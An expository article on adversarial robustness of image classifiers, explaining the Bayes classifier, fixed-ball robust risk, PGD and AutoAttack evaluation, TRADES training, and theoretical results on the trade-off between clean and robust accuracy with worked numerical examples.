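# Adversarial perturbations limited by the Bayes decision boundary, and their effect on clean and robust accuracy

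## The Bayes classifier, norm-bounded attacks and the two kinds of accuracy

A classifier assigns each input, typically an image, to one of several classes. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the correct answer when someone alters the input slightly to cause an error. The usual test of robustness sets a distance ε, called the budget, and requires the correct answer at every input within that distance of a test point. These inputs form the fixed ball around the point, "fixed" because the budget is the same for every point.

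Suppose two test points, a cat and a dog, lie closer together than the budget, so that each is inside the other's ball. To be robust at the cat, a classifier must answer "cat" throughout the cat's ball, including at the dog, but robustness at the dog requires it to answer "dog" there. No classifier can do both, because it gives only one answer per input. The same conflict arises whenever the points are less than two budgets apart, because the midpoint between them then belongs to both balls.

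Some researchers accept that making a classifier more robust lowers its accuracy. Others argue that the test is at fault, and forbid perturbations that cross the decision boundary of the most accurate classifier possible.

### The most accurate classifier possible

For two classes, −1 and +1, the conditional class probability η(x) is the probability that an input x belongs to class +1. The Bayes classifier answers +1 where η(x) is above one half and −1 where it is below. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write this rule as sign(2η(x) − 1) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. With more than two classes, the Bayes classifier picks the class with the largest conditional probability. No classifier has a lower error on unperturbed data, because at any input every other answer is wrong at least as often.

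The lowest possible error need not be zero. Suppose a clinic measures one number between 0 and 1 for each patient, with all values equally common, and wants to predict a disease. Below 0.4 nobody has the disease. Between 0.4 and 0.5 it affects 20% of patients, between 0.5 and 0.6 it affects 80%, and above 0.6 everybody has it. The Bayes classifier predicts the disease from 0.5 upwards. A fifth of all patients fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and the classifier is wrong about a fifth of them, so its error rate, called the Bayes error, is 4%. A bigger model or data from more patients would not reduce it, because the measurement does not contain the information needed to avoid these errors. The Bayes boundary is the set of inputs where the Bayes classifier changes its answer, which in this example is the single value 0.5.

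Data in this example occur only between 0 and 1, a region called the support. A measurement of 1.3 never occurs, so the data do not determine its class probability, and two rules that disagree at 1.3 can both be Bayes classifiers. This matters a good deal for images. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) discuss a photograph of a panda with faint noise added. They place the noisy image outside the support because it is no longer a photograph, although any human still recognises the panda. They therefore define a separate "ground-truth classifier", modelled on human judgement, which agrees with the Bayes classifier on the support and also covers inputs outside it.

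### Budgets and risks

A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ. The two that dominate this literature are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The l-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, while the l2 norm measures straight-line distance. Each pixel in a colour image has three coordinates, the strengths of red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the adversary raise or lower every colour value in the image independently by up to 8 on the original scale, about 3% of the full range. For example, a value of 100 could end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

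An l2 budget instead limits the overall size of the perturbation. CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. An l2 budget of 0.5 allows every value to change by about 2.3 steps, or a single value to change by about 127 steps if the others stay the same.

In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use these two budgets for CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They took the values from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the true class should stay the same throughout the ball. Croce and colleagues thus assume that the class is unchanged within the budget, while Petersen and Zech require it by definition, counting an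 altered input as an adversarial example only if its true class matches that of the original. The two approaches agree as long as the assumption holds, but it must fail once the budget is large enough. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note that an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any image uniformly grey.

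With the ball in place, the two error rates of a classifier f are

$$R(f) = \Pr\big[f(X)\neq Y\big], \qquad R_\epsilon(f) = \Pr\big[\text{some } X' \text{ with } \|X'-X\|\le\epsilon \text{ has } f(X')\neq Y\big].$$

The clean risk R is the probability of misclassifying an unperturbed input, and clean accuracy is one minus R. The fixed-ball robust risk is the probability that at least one perturbation in an input's ball produces a wrong answer, and robust accuracy is one minus this risk. Since the ball contains the original input, robust risk is never below clean risk.

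If an adversary can shift each measurement in the clinic by up to 0.05, it can obtain either diagnosis from the Bayes classifier for every patient between 0.45 and 0.55. These patients, a tenth of the total, all count as errors. Another tenth lie in the rest of the mixed zone, where a fifth of the diagnoses were already wrong, which adds 2%. The robust risk is therefore 12%, against a clean risk of 4%. The extra 8 points come entirely from patients whom the classifier diagnoses correctly but whose measurements lie within 0.05 of its decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues call this part the boundary error, and robust risk always equals clean risk plus boundary error.

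### Training against an adversary

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to lower its average loss on the training examples. The loss L is a smooth substitute for the error count. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Adversarial training puts an adversary inside the average. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, whose roots go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, the goal is

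$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, X+\delta,\, Y)\Big].$$

For each training image, the inner maximization finds the perturbation in the fixed ball that gives the current network its highest loss. The outer minimization then changes the parameters to lower the loss on these perturbed images. The changed network is vulnerable to different perturbations, so the training program searches for new ones at the next step.

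It isn't obvious that this alternation works, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, partly justifies it. For smooth functions, a parameter change that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues concede that real networks violate the theorem's assumptions, because the networks' functions have kinks and the search finds only approximate maxima. In their experiments, however, the loss on perturbed training images still fell consistently.

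Their paper also contains a drawing that contrasts with the example of the cat and the dog. A straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through several of the squares around them (in two dimensions, an l-infinity ball is a square). A winding curve separates both the points and the squares. Robust classification can therefore require a more flexible model than ordinary classification. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong adversary, some ended up assigning every input to the same class. But the squares in the drawing do not overlap, and extra flexibility does not help where balls of different classes do overlap.

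### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it, and according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) it has become the standard attack for evaluating defences. For one image and an l-infinity budget the procedure is this:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point in its fixed ball.
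2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values at the current point. Its sign shows, for each value, whether an increase or a decrease raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball, by resetting any value that has left it to the nearest permitted one.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

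As a formula, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of 2. Suppose the random start moves a colour value from 100 to 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The first step moves the value to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. For an l2 budget, each step has a fixed length and follows the direction of the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until it fits within the budget. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step as large as the entire budget.

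If PGD finds a perturbation that causes a wrong answer, the image is not robust. But PGD can miss such perturbations elsewhere in the ball, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true value. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient method is known. Certified methods prove that no perturbation in the ball can cause a wrong answer for a given image. They give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is often far below the true value.

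The looseness of the upper bound depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested several attacks on one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its measured robust accuracy fell as the search improved, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Mądry and colleagues believed that PGD was close to the strongest attack possible using gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball for a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly. Their belief has held up fairly well for their own networks, but not for many later defences. Croce and Hein (2020) identified two reasons for this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

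PGD can fail because of its fixed step size, since a poor choice leaves the search stuck at a mediocre loss. It can also fail because of the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any classification. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients had vanished almost everywhere, divided its scores by a constant, and found that ordinary PGD then worked, so part of the model's apparent robustness had come from the scale of its scores.

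Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a row. The first two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, starting at twice the budget and halving it when progress stalls. One of them replaces cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only the network's outputs for thousands of trial inputs. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four, so adding an attack can never raise the score. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

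RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models under common perturbation budgets. Its organisers admit only classifiers that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying, because breaking these rules tends to defeat the attacks without making the classifier more robust. The scores are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy. One admitted model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and it fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once. They now flag any model on which Square Attack finds noticeably more errors than the gradient-based attacks. Such a gap suggests that the gradients are misleading.

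*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognise nearly all of its perturbed images. This matters when judging the risk to a real system, but it matters less for robust accuracy as defined above, which concerns every input in the ball, whether or not a detector would notice it.

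### Where the lost accuracy goes

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard of late 2020, an ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The entry for Mądry and colleagues had 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues found that every model in their collection with high robustness at this budget had noticeably lower clean accuracy than ordinary training achieves.

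Researchers disagree about the cause of the accuracy loss. It may come from the data, if the classes lie so close together that any classifier robust over the whole ball must give up some correct answers. It may come from the definition of robustness, which requires the old answer even at perturbed inputs whose true class has changed. Or training may have failed to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, for lack of examples or network capacity. Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, confine the adversary to one side of the Bayes boundary, but they grant that changed classes do not explain the loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where perturbations cause no noticeable change of class. They count limited capacity as an important cause there. If they are right, a new definition would by itself recover little of the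 accuracy lost at that budget, because the fixed balls would seldom reach the Bayes boundary.

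## The case that accuracy and robustness conflict

If the data themselves make robust classifiers less accurate, no larger network or better training method can recover the lost accuracy. Researchers who argue that the data cause this loss measure robustness over a ball of fixed radius around each input, and their conclusion depends on that choice.

### Why use a fixed ball

A dataset contains labels only for its own images, so a researcher who tests a classifier on new inputs needs another way to label them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, describes the usual solution, which is to give every input in the ball around a labelled example that example's label. This works as long as the perturbation budget is too small to change the true class. Anyone can check whether an attack stayed within the budget by measuring the difference between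 the original and perturbed images, without knowing where the true classes change.

A more natural rule would allow any change that people can't perceive, but Zhang and colleagues point out that "imperceptible similarity" is hard to define in a measurable way. A limit based on the Bayes boundary has the same problem, since nobody can compute that boundary for photographs. A defender who plans only for adversaries that stay within this limit is relying on something nobody can check or enforce.

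The fixed ball also makes sense when the perturbation doesn't change what the label describes. Suppose a faulty instrument in the clinic lowers a sick patient's reading from 0.52 to 0.48. The Bayes classifier now predicts no disease, but the patient is still sick, so this should count as an error, as it does under the fixed-ball risk. The argument is weaker for photographs, because their labels describe what the image shows, which a perturbation can change.

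This does not make the ball a realistic model of attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) finds no concrete security scenario that requires it. The paper says the ball began as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and that its clear rules made much follow-up research possible. Researchers hoped that solutions would carry over to other kinds of attack, but the best ones seem not to.

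### Clean error plus boundary error

In a robust error, the answer is either wrong already at the original input, or right there and wrong elsewhere in the ball. The first case gives the clean risk and the second the boundary error, so the two add up to the robust risk:

$$R_\epsilon(f) = R(f) + \Pr\big[f(X)=Y \text{ and some } X' \text{ with } \|X'-X\|\le\epsilon \text{ has } f(X')\neq f(X)\big].$$

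The equation alone doesn't imply a conflict, because one classifier might minimise both clean and robust risk. Zhang and colleagues therefore give an example in which no classifier minimises both.

One example divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes as wide as the perturbation budget, alternating between class −1 and class +1. With a budget of 0.1, there are ten stripes. The Bayes classifier follows them exactly and has no clean error. But every point lies within 0.1 of a stripe of the other class, so the adversary can always change the answer, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that answers +1 everywhere is wrong on half the points, but the adversary can't change any of its answers, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible here.

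The example is extreme because the budget is as wide as the stripes. If the stripes keep their width and the budget shrinks to 0.01, the adversary can push a point across one of the nine boundaries only if it starts within 0.01 of that boundary. The robust error of the Bayes classifier is then 18%.

### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues based a training method, TRADES, on the decomposition. Training can't minimise the two error terms directly, because an error count changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. TRADES therefore replaces each term with a smoother upper bound.

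With two classes, the network's answer is the sign of a score s(x). The product s(X)s(X′) is negative exactly when the network's answers at the original input X and the perturbed input X′ differ. The hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), is above 1 for every negative a. The largest value of φ(s(X)s(X′)) over X′ in the ball is therefore at least 1 whenever the adversary can change the answer, so its average is at least the boundary error. Dividing the product by a positive constant λ doesn't change its sign, so the bound holds for every such λ.

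For the clean error, Zhang and colleagues use an older result in statistics. It applies to "classification-calibrated" losses, for which deciding against the Bayes classifier always costs extra loss. For the hinge loss, a classifier's clean error exceeds the Bayes error R* by no more than its average loss exceeds the lowest possible average loss. Writing R_φ(s) for the average of φ(s(X)Y), and R_φ* for its lowest possible value, the two bounds together give

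$$R_\epsilon(s) - R^* \;\le\; \big[R_\varphi(s) - R_\varphi^*\big] + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\varphi\big(s(X)s(X')/\lambda\big).$$

They also prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data distributions. For more than two classes, they let p(x) stand for the network's class probabilities and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(p(X),Y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} L(p(X),p(X'))\Big],$$

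where L is the cross-entropy. The first term compares the network's answer on the original image with the label. The second compares its answers on the original and perturbed images with each other, and does not use the label at all. Ordinary adversarial training, in contrast, compares the answer on the perturbed image with the label. The search for the perturbed image uses PGD and starts from slight random noise, because the gradient of the second term is zero at the original image.

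The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the second term, which measures consistency. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, with the rest going to "dog". The first term is 0.11 and the unweighted second term is 0.55. If 1/λ is 1, the total loss is 0.66. If 1/λ is 6, the second term contributes 3.31, and training mostly pushes the two predictions to agree.

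In the stripes example, a very large λ leads to the Bayes classifier and a very small one to the constant answer. Zhang and colleagues saw the same tradeoff in a network trained on CIFAR-10, where increasing 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. This result comes from one network and one method, so it can't show that every classifier must lose as much clean accuracy.

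### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contains a proof that covers every classifier. In its data model, the class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

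With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the correct sign 99.9% of the time because most of the noise cancels out. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to exceed the 95% accuracy that the strong feature gives on its own.

An adversary with an l-infinity budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class. For an input of class +1, this moves the mean of these features from 0.03 to −0.03, which is their mean in class −1. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so the budget is too small to change its sign.

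This attack limits every classifier, for the following reason. Consider inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features follow the pattern of class −1. In unperturbed data they belong to class −1, and they make up the 5% of that class in which the strong feature is misleading. Under attack, the 95% of class +1 whose strong feature is correct look the same. No classifier can tell these two groups apart. Answering +1 is right for the attacked inputs and wrong for the unperturbed ones, so each percentage point of clean error buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy. When the strong and weak features agree, the exchange rate is much worse, at 1/19 of a point. In general,

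$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More data would not remove this limit, since the theorem also applies to the Bayes classifier.

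Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed training in this model, using a linear classifier called a support vector machine and a slightly larger η, of at least 4/√d. Ordinary training gave it more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training made it ignore the weak features, which brought both accuracies to 95%. So adversarial training works as intended here, and clean accuracy falls because the classifier ignores features that the adversary controls.

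The objection to fixed balls applies to this proof. Tsipras and colleagues write that the adversary makes the weak features look "as if belonging to the wrong class". In the numerical example, the Bayes classifier classifies more than 99.9% of unperturbed inputs correctly, and the attack changes its prediction on about 99% of them. Nearly all the perturbations in the proof therefore cross the Bayes boundary, and the proof doesn't apply to an adversary who can't cross it.

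The fixed ball can still be defended here, because the strong feature hasn't changed and someone who looks only at that feature would see the old class. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people may be insensitive to brittle features that help machine-learning models score well on benchmarks. The disagreement is therefore about whether the true class of a perturbed input is determined by the statistics of unperturbed data or by something more stable, such as human judgement. Tsipras and colleagues call the right choice of perturbations "a domain specific question".

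Tsipras and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that an inherent tension between robustness and accuracy "exists", but in the latest version they write that it "may exist". The weaker wording fits their theorem better, since the theorem proves a conflict for one family of distributions and leaves open whether the same conflict occurs for photographs.

### Exact results for normal distributions

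*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives the exact optimal robust classifier for two normally distributed classes with equal spread and an l2 budget. In one dimension, for any classifier there is a threshold that does at least as well on both clean and robust error. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions containing a given share of a normal distribution's probability, a half-line gains the least probability when its edge moves outward by ε. A threshold divides the line into two half-lines, which leaves the adversary as few points as possible to attack. A flat boundary does the same in higher dimensions.

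Suppose the two classes have means +1 and −1 and variance 1, and the adversary can shift each input by at most 0.5. Against a threshold classifier, its best attack is to shift every input of class +1 down by 0.5 and every input of class −1 up by 0.5. The robust problem is therefore equivalent to ordinary classification with class means of +0.5 and −0.5.

If a share π of the data belongs to class +1 and the means are +m and −m, the best threshold is the point where both classes are equally probable:

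$$c = \frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

with m = 1 for clean error and m = 1 − ε = 0.5 for robust error.

When the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero, so the best threshold is 0 for both clean and robust accuracy. The error is 15.9% on clean inputs and 30.9% under attack. No classifier does better on either measure, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict here.

With 80% of the data in class +1, the best thresholds differ:

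| | Threshold −0.69 (lowest clean error) | Threshold −1.39 (lowest robust error) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Robust error | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Clean error within the common class | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Clean error within the rare class | 37.9% | 65.0% |

Moving the threshold lowers robust error by 2.2 points and raises clean error by 2.5 points. The entire increase in clean error comes from the rare class, with nearly two thirds of its unperturbed inputs now misclassified. The Bayes classifier's robust error against this adversary is 20.8%, worse than the 20% from always predicting +1. As the budget grows, the robust threshold moves further out. At a budget of 0.9 it reaches −6.9, where the best robust classifier almost never predicts −1.

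Dobriban and colleagues stress that this conflict remains regardless of the training method, amount of data or computation, or type of model, but its size depends on how much the classes overlap. If the means in the 80/20 case are +3 and −3 instead, the two thresholds are −0.23 and −0.28, and both give a clean error of 0.11%.

Equal class sizes remove the conflict for two classes but not always for three. Suppose three equally common classes have means −1, 0 and +1, and the budget is 0.4. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 to the middle class, with a clean error of 41.1% and a robust error of 61.4%. Among classifiers that give each class a single interval, the formula of Dobriban and colleagues selects one that never predicts the middle class. Its clean error is higher, at 43.9%, but its robust error is lower, at 51.6%.

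Including a class in a classifier's predictions improves robust accuracy only if the class's region is wide enough. If the region is an interval narrower than twice the perturbation budget, the adversary can push every point in it across an edge, so no prediction there is robustly correct. The adversary can also push inputs from neighbouring classes into the interval, where they are misclassified. A tiny change in the class proportions can therefore make the best robust classifier add or drop a whole class.

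### Signs of the conflict in trained models

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports that multiple studies have found a significant trade-off between accuracy and robustness. An early one, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), compares 18 ImageNet models. Attacks on the more accurate models tended to succeed with smaller perturbations. On the fitted curve for l-infinity attacks, the perturbation needed shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. However, these models were trained in the ordinary way, with no attempt to make them robust. The comparison therefore shows that higher accuracy doesn't bring robustness by itself, which is a weaker claim than that the two conflict.

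Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same CIFAR-10 network. Ordinary training gave 92.2% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy at 8/255, while adversarial training gave 79.6% and 41.9%. To test whether the network was losing clean accuracy only because it never saw unperturbed images, they mixed some into each training batch. Clean accuracy rose by about 5 points, but robust accuracy fell by about 4. At a budget of 2/255, full adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 2.6 points.

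They also looked for weak features in real images by training linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a cut-off that depended on the budget. When they instead used ordinary training and added pixels in order of decreasing correlation, the pixels added after the strongest ones raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. The mechanism in their theorem therefore occurs in real data, at least for a linear classifier on a simple task.

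A shortage of training data could explain the loss of accuracy in larger networks, so Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set. With few examples, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the perturbed images served as extra training data. With more examples, the gain shrank and then became a loss. If adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only for lack of data, adding examples should have had the opposite effect. But the experiment ends with the full training set, and it can't rule out that much more data, or a network with more capacity, would eliminate the loss.

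## The best possible classifier against a fixed perturbation ball

Dobriban and colleagues could write down the best robust classifier for two normal distributions, which is a single threshold, but nobody can write one down for most data. Any classifier with the lowest possible robust risk over the fixed ball is called an adversarial Bayes classifier. Its robust risk is the part of the error that no training method can remove.

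### The answer at one input affects its neighbours

We can find the ordinary Bayes classifier by considering each input separately. This does not work for minimizing robust risk, because the loss at an input depends on the classifier's predictions throughout the ball around it.

Suppose we change the clinic's Bayes classifier so that it outputs "disease" at the single value 0.3. The clean risk stays at 4%, because the probability of measuring exactly 0.3 is zero. But with a budget of 0.05, the adversary can now move every measurement between 0.25 and 0.35 to 0.3. The patients in this range are all healthy and make up a tenth of all patients, so the robust risk rises from 12% to 22%.

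Finding the best robust classifier therefore means comparing whole regions. If A is the region where a classifier answers +1, its robust risk is

$$R_\epsilon(A) = \Pr[Y=-1,\ X \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } A] + \Pr[Y=+1,\ X \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of the rest}].$$

The two expanded regions overlap in a strip around the decision boundary, and every input in the strip counts as an error whatever its class.

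It isn't obvious that any classifier reaches the lowest possible value. Classifiers might keep getting better without there being a best one, just as 1/x² gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that a best classifier exists for two classes and a ball in any norm, provided that at least one class has a density, meaning that its probability is spread over a volume, with none concentrated on single points or thin surfaces. The extended version corrects the theorem in their original conference paper, which omitted this condition.

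The proof takes a sequence of regions whose robust risks approach the lowest possible value, and the hard step is to find a subsequence that converges. Expanding the regions by ε makes this possible, because every point of an expanded region lies in a ball of radius ε inside that region, so the region's boundary has zero volume. Awasthi and colleagues then show that the limiting region's robust risk is no higher than that lowest value.

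They also prove that there is always an optimal classifier whose +1 region is a union of balls of radius ε, and also one whose −1 region is such a union. If a spike of the +1 region is too thin to hold such a ball, the adversary can push every input out of it, so removing the spike never raises the robust risk. Inputs near the boundary remain vulnerable, so no classifier that uses both labels can be robust at every input.

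### Pairs of inputs that the adversary can bring together

*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a formula for the lowest possible robust risk. The paper uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Bhagoji and colleagues had published a similar result shortly before.

Suppose six equally likely inputs lie on a line, with class −1 at 0, 2 and 8 and class +1 at 1, 5 and 9, and the adversary can move each input by at most 1. The adversary can move the inputs at 0 and 1 to their midpoint, 0.5, where every classifier gives them the same label and so gets one wrong. The inputs at 8 and 9 can meet at 8.5 in the same way. The inputs at 1 and 2 could also meet, but each input may belong to only one pair, since otherwise we could count a single error twice. The input at 5 is too far from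 2 and 8 to meet either. There are therefore at most two pairs, and every classifier makes at least one robust error in each, so no classifier has a robust error below 2/6, or 33%.

A classifier that outputs −1 below 3.5 and +1 above reaches this floor, because it misclassifies only the inputs at 1 and 8. The Bayes classifier gets all six unperturbed inputs right. Under attack, it classifies only the input at 5 correctly, so its robust error is 83%.

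For two equally common classes with distributions p₀ and p₁, the general formula is

$$R_\epsilon^* = \tfrac12\big[1 - D_\epsilon(p_0,p_1)\big].$$

Here D_ε is the smallest share of each class that must remain unpaired when the members of a pair may be at most 2ε apart. In the example it is one third, which gives the same 33%. No classifier can beat this value, by the argument about midpoints. It is harder to show that classifiers can get down to it, and Pydi and Jog rely on Strassen's theorem, a classical result. By this theorem, whenever much of one class must stay unpaired, there is a region that holds much of that class and has little of the other class within 2ε. A classifier can safely assign that region to the first class.

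With a budget of zero, only identical inputs can form pairs, and the formula gives the Bayes error. If all of one class can be paired with the other, no classifier does better than chance. This happened with the stripes as wide as the budget, where the lowest robust error was 50%.

The formula also shows that no classifier for the clinic has a lower robust risk than the Bayes classifier. The classes there are equally common, and pairs may be 0.1 apart. The sick patients between 0.5 and 0.6 are 8% of the total, and each can pair with a healthy patient 0.1 lower. The sick patients between 0.4 and 0.5, another 2%, can also pair with healthy patients 0.1 below them. The healthy patients between 0.5 and 0.6, also 2%, can pair with sick patients 0.1 above them. These pairs force an error on 12% of patients, which is exactly the robust risk of the Bayes classifier.

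The floor also equals the largest Bayes error that the adversary can create by moving each input of the two classes by at most ε. In the six-input example, the adversary moves 0 and 1 to 0.5, and 8 and 9 to 8.5. The classes are then equally likely at each of these points, so even the Bayes classifier for the moved data is wrong about a third of the time overall. An adversary barred from crossing the original Bayes boundary could not bring these pairs together.

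Pydi and Jog computed the lowest possible robust error for CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. It was above zero at some perturbation budgets, so no classifier can be fully robust at those budgets, even on the training images. Whether this happens at commonly used budgets depends on the distance between the closest images of opposite classes. Pydi and Jog also derived a simpler lower bound from the average distance that images of one class must be moved to match the distribution of the other, but they found that such bounds are often too loose to be useful.

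### Optimal classifiers that differ in clean error

In the clinic example, every threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 achieves the minimum robust risk of 12%, but the clean risk varies from 4% at 0.5 to 7% at either end of the range. Frank (2024) studies such ties in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* and works out several one-dimensional examples.

In one of them, inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The probability of class +1 is 1/4 up to 0 and 3/4 above it, so the Bayes classifier has its threshold at 0 and a clean error of 25%. Consider a threshold y no further than ε from 0, with +1 as the answer above it. The adversary can cause an error for every class +1 input below y + ε and every class −1 input above y − ε. The density of class +1 is 1/8 to the left of 0 and 3/8 to the right, and for class −1 it is the other way round. The robust error is therefore

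$$\underbrace{\tfrac18 + \tfrac38(y+\epsilon)}_{\text{class }+1} + \underbrace{\tfrac18 + \tfrac38(\epsilon-y)}_{\text{class }-1} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34\epsilon.$$

Robust error does not depend on the threshold y, because moving y to the right exposes more of class +1 and protects an equal amount of class −1. Clean error is 1/4 + |y|/4, which grows as y moves away from 0 because the inputs between 0 and y get the less probable label.

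With a budget of 0.2, every threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 has the lowest possible robust error, 40%. The threshold at 0 has a clean error of 25%, while the thresholds at −0.2 and 0.2 have 30%. Someone who looked only at robust error could choose any of them, and might wrongly conclude that robustness requires the extra 5 points of clean error. At a budget of 1/3, the robust error reaches 50%, and always giving the same answer becomes just as good. Beyond that budget, only the constant classifiers are optimal, and their clean error is 50%, so minimizing robust error does require giving up clean accuracy.

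Ties can also arise in regions where robustness is impossible anyway. In another of Frank's examples, class −1 occupies the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 and makes up 10% of the data, while class +1 fills the rest of the range from −1 to 1. With a budget of 1/8, always answering +1 is optimal and has a robust error of 10%. Answering −1 between −1/8 and 1/8 leaves the robust error unchanged, because the adversary can still push every class −1 input out of that stretch and no class +1 input into its interior. But it halves the clean error, from 10% to 5%. (Frank's own formula puts the difference at 20 points, which can't be right when class −1 is only a tenth of the data.)

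In the second example, the answers within the middle stretch can follow any pattern without changing the robust error. In the first, only clean thresholds are optimal, and mixing both answers between −0.2 and 0.2 would increase the error. Frank therefore treats two optimal classifiers as equivalent if every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also optimal. By this definition, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in the second example but not in the first. The usual definition, which treats two classifiers as equivalent if they differ with probability zero, doesn't work here because changing the clinic's answer at one value added 10 points to its robust risk.

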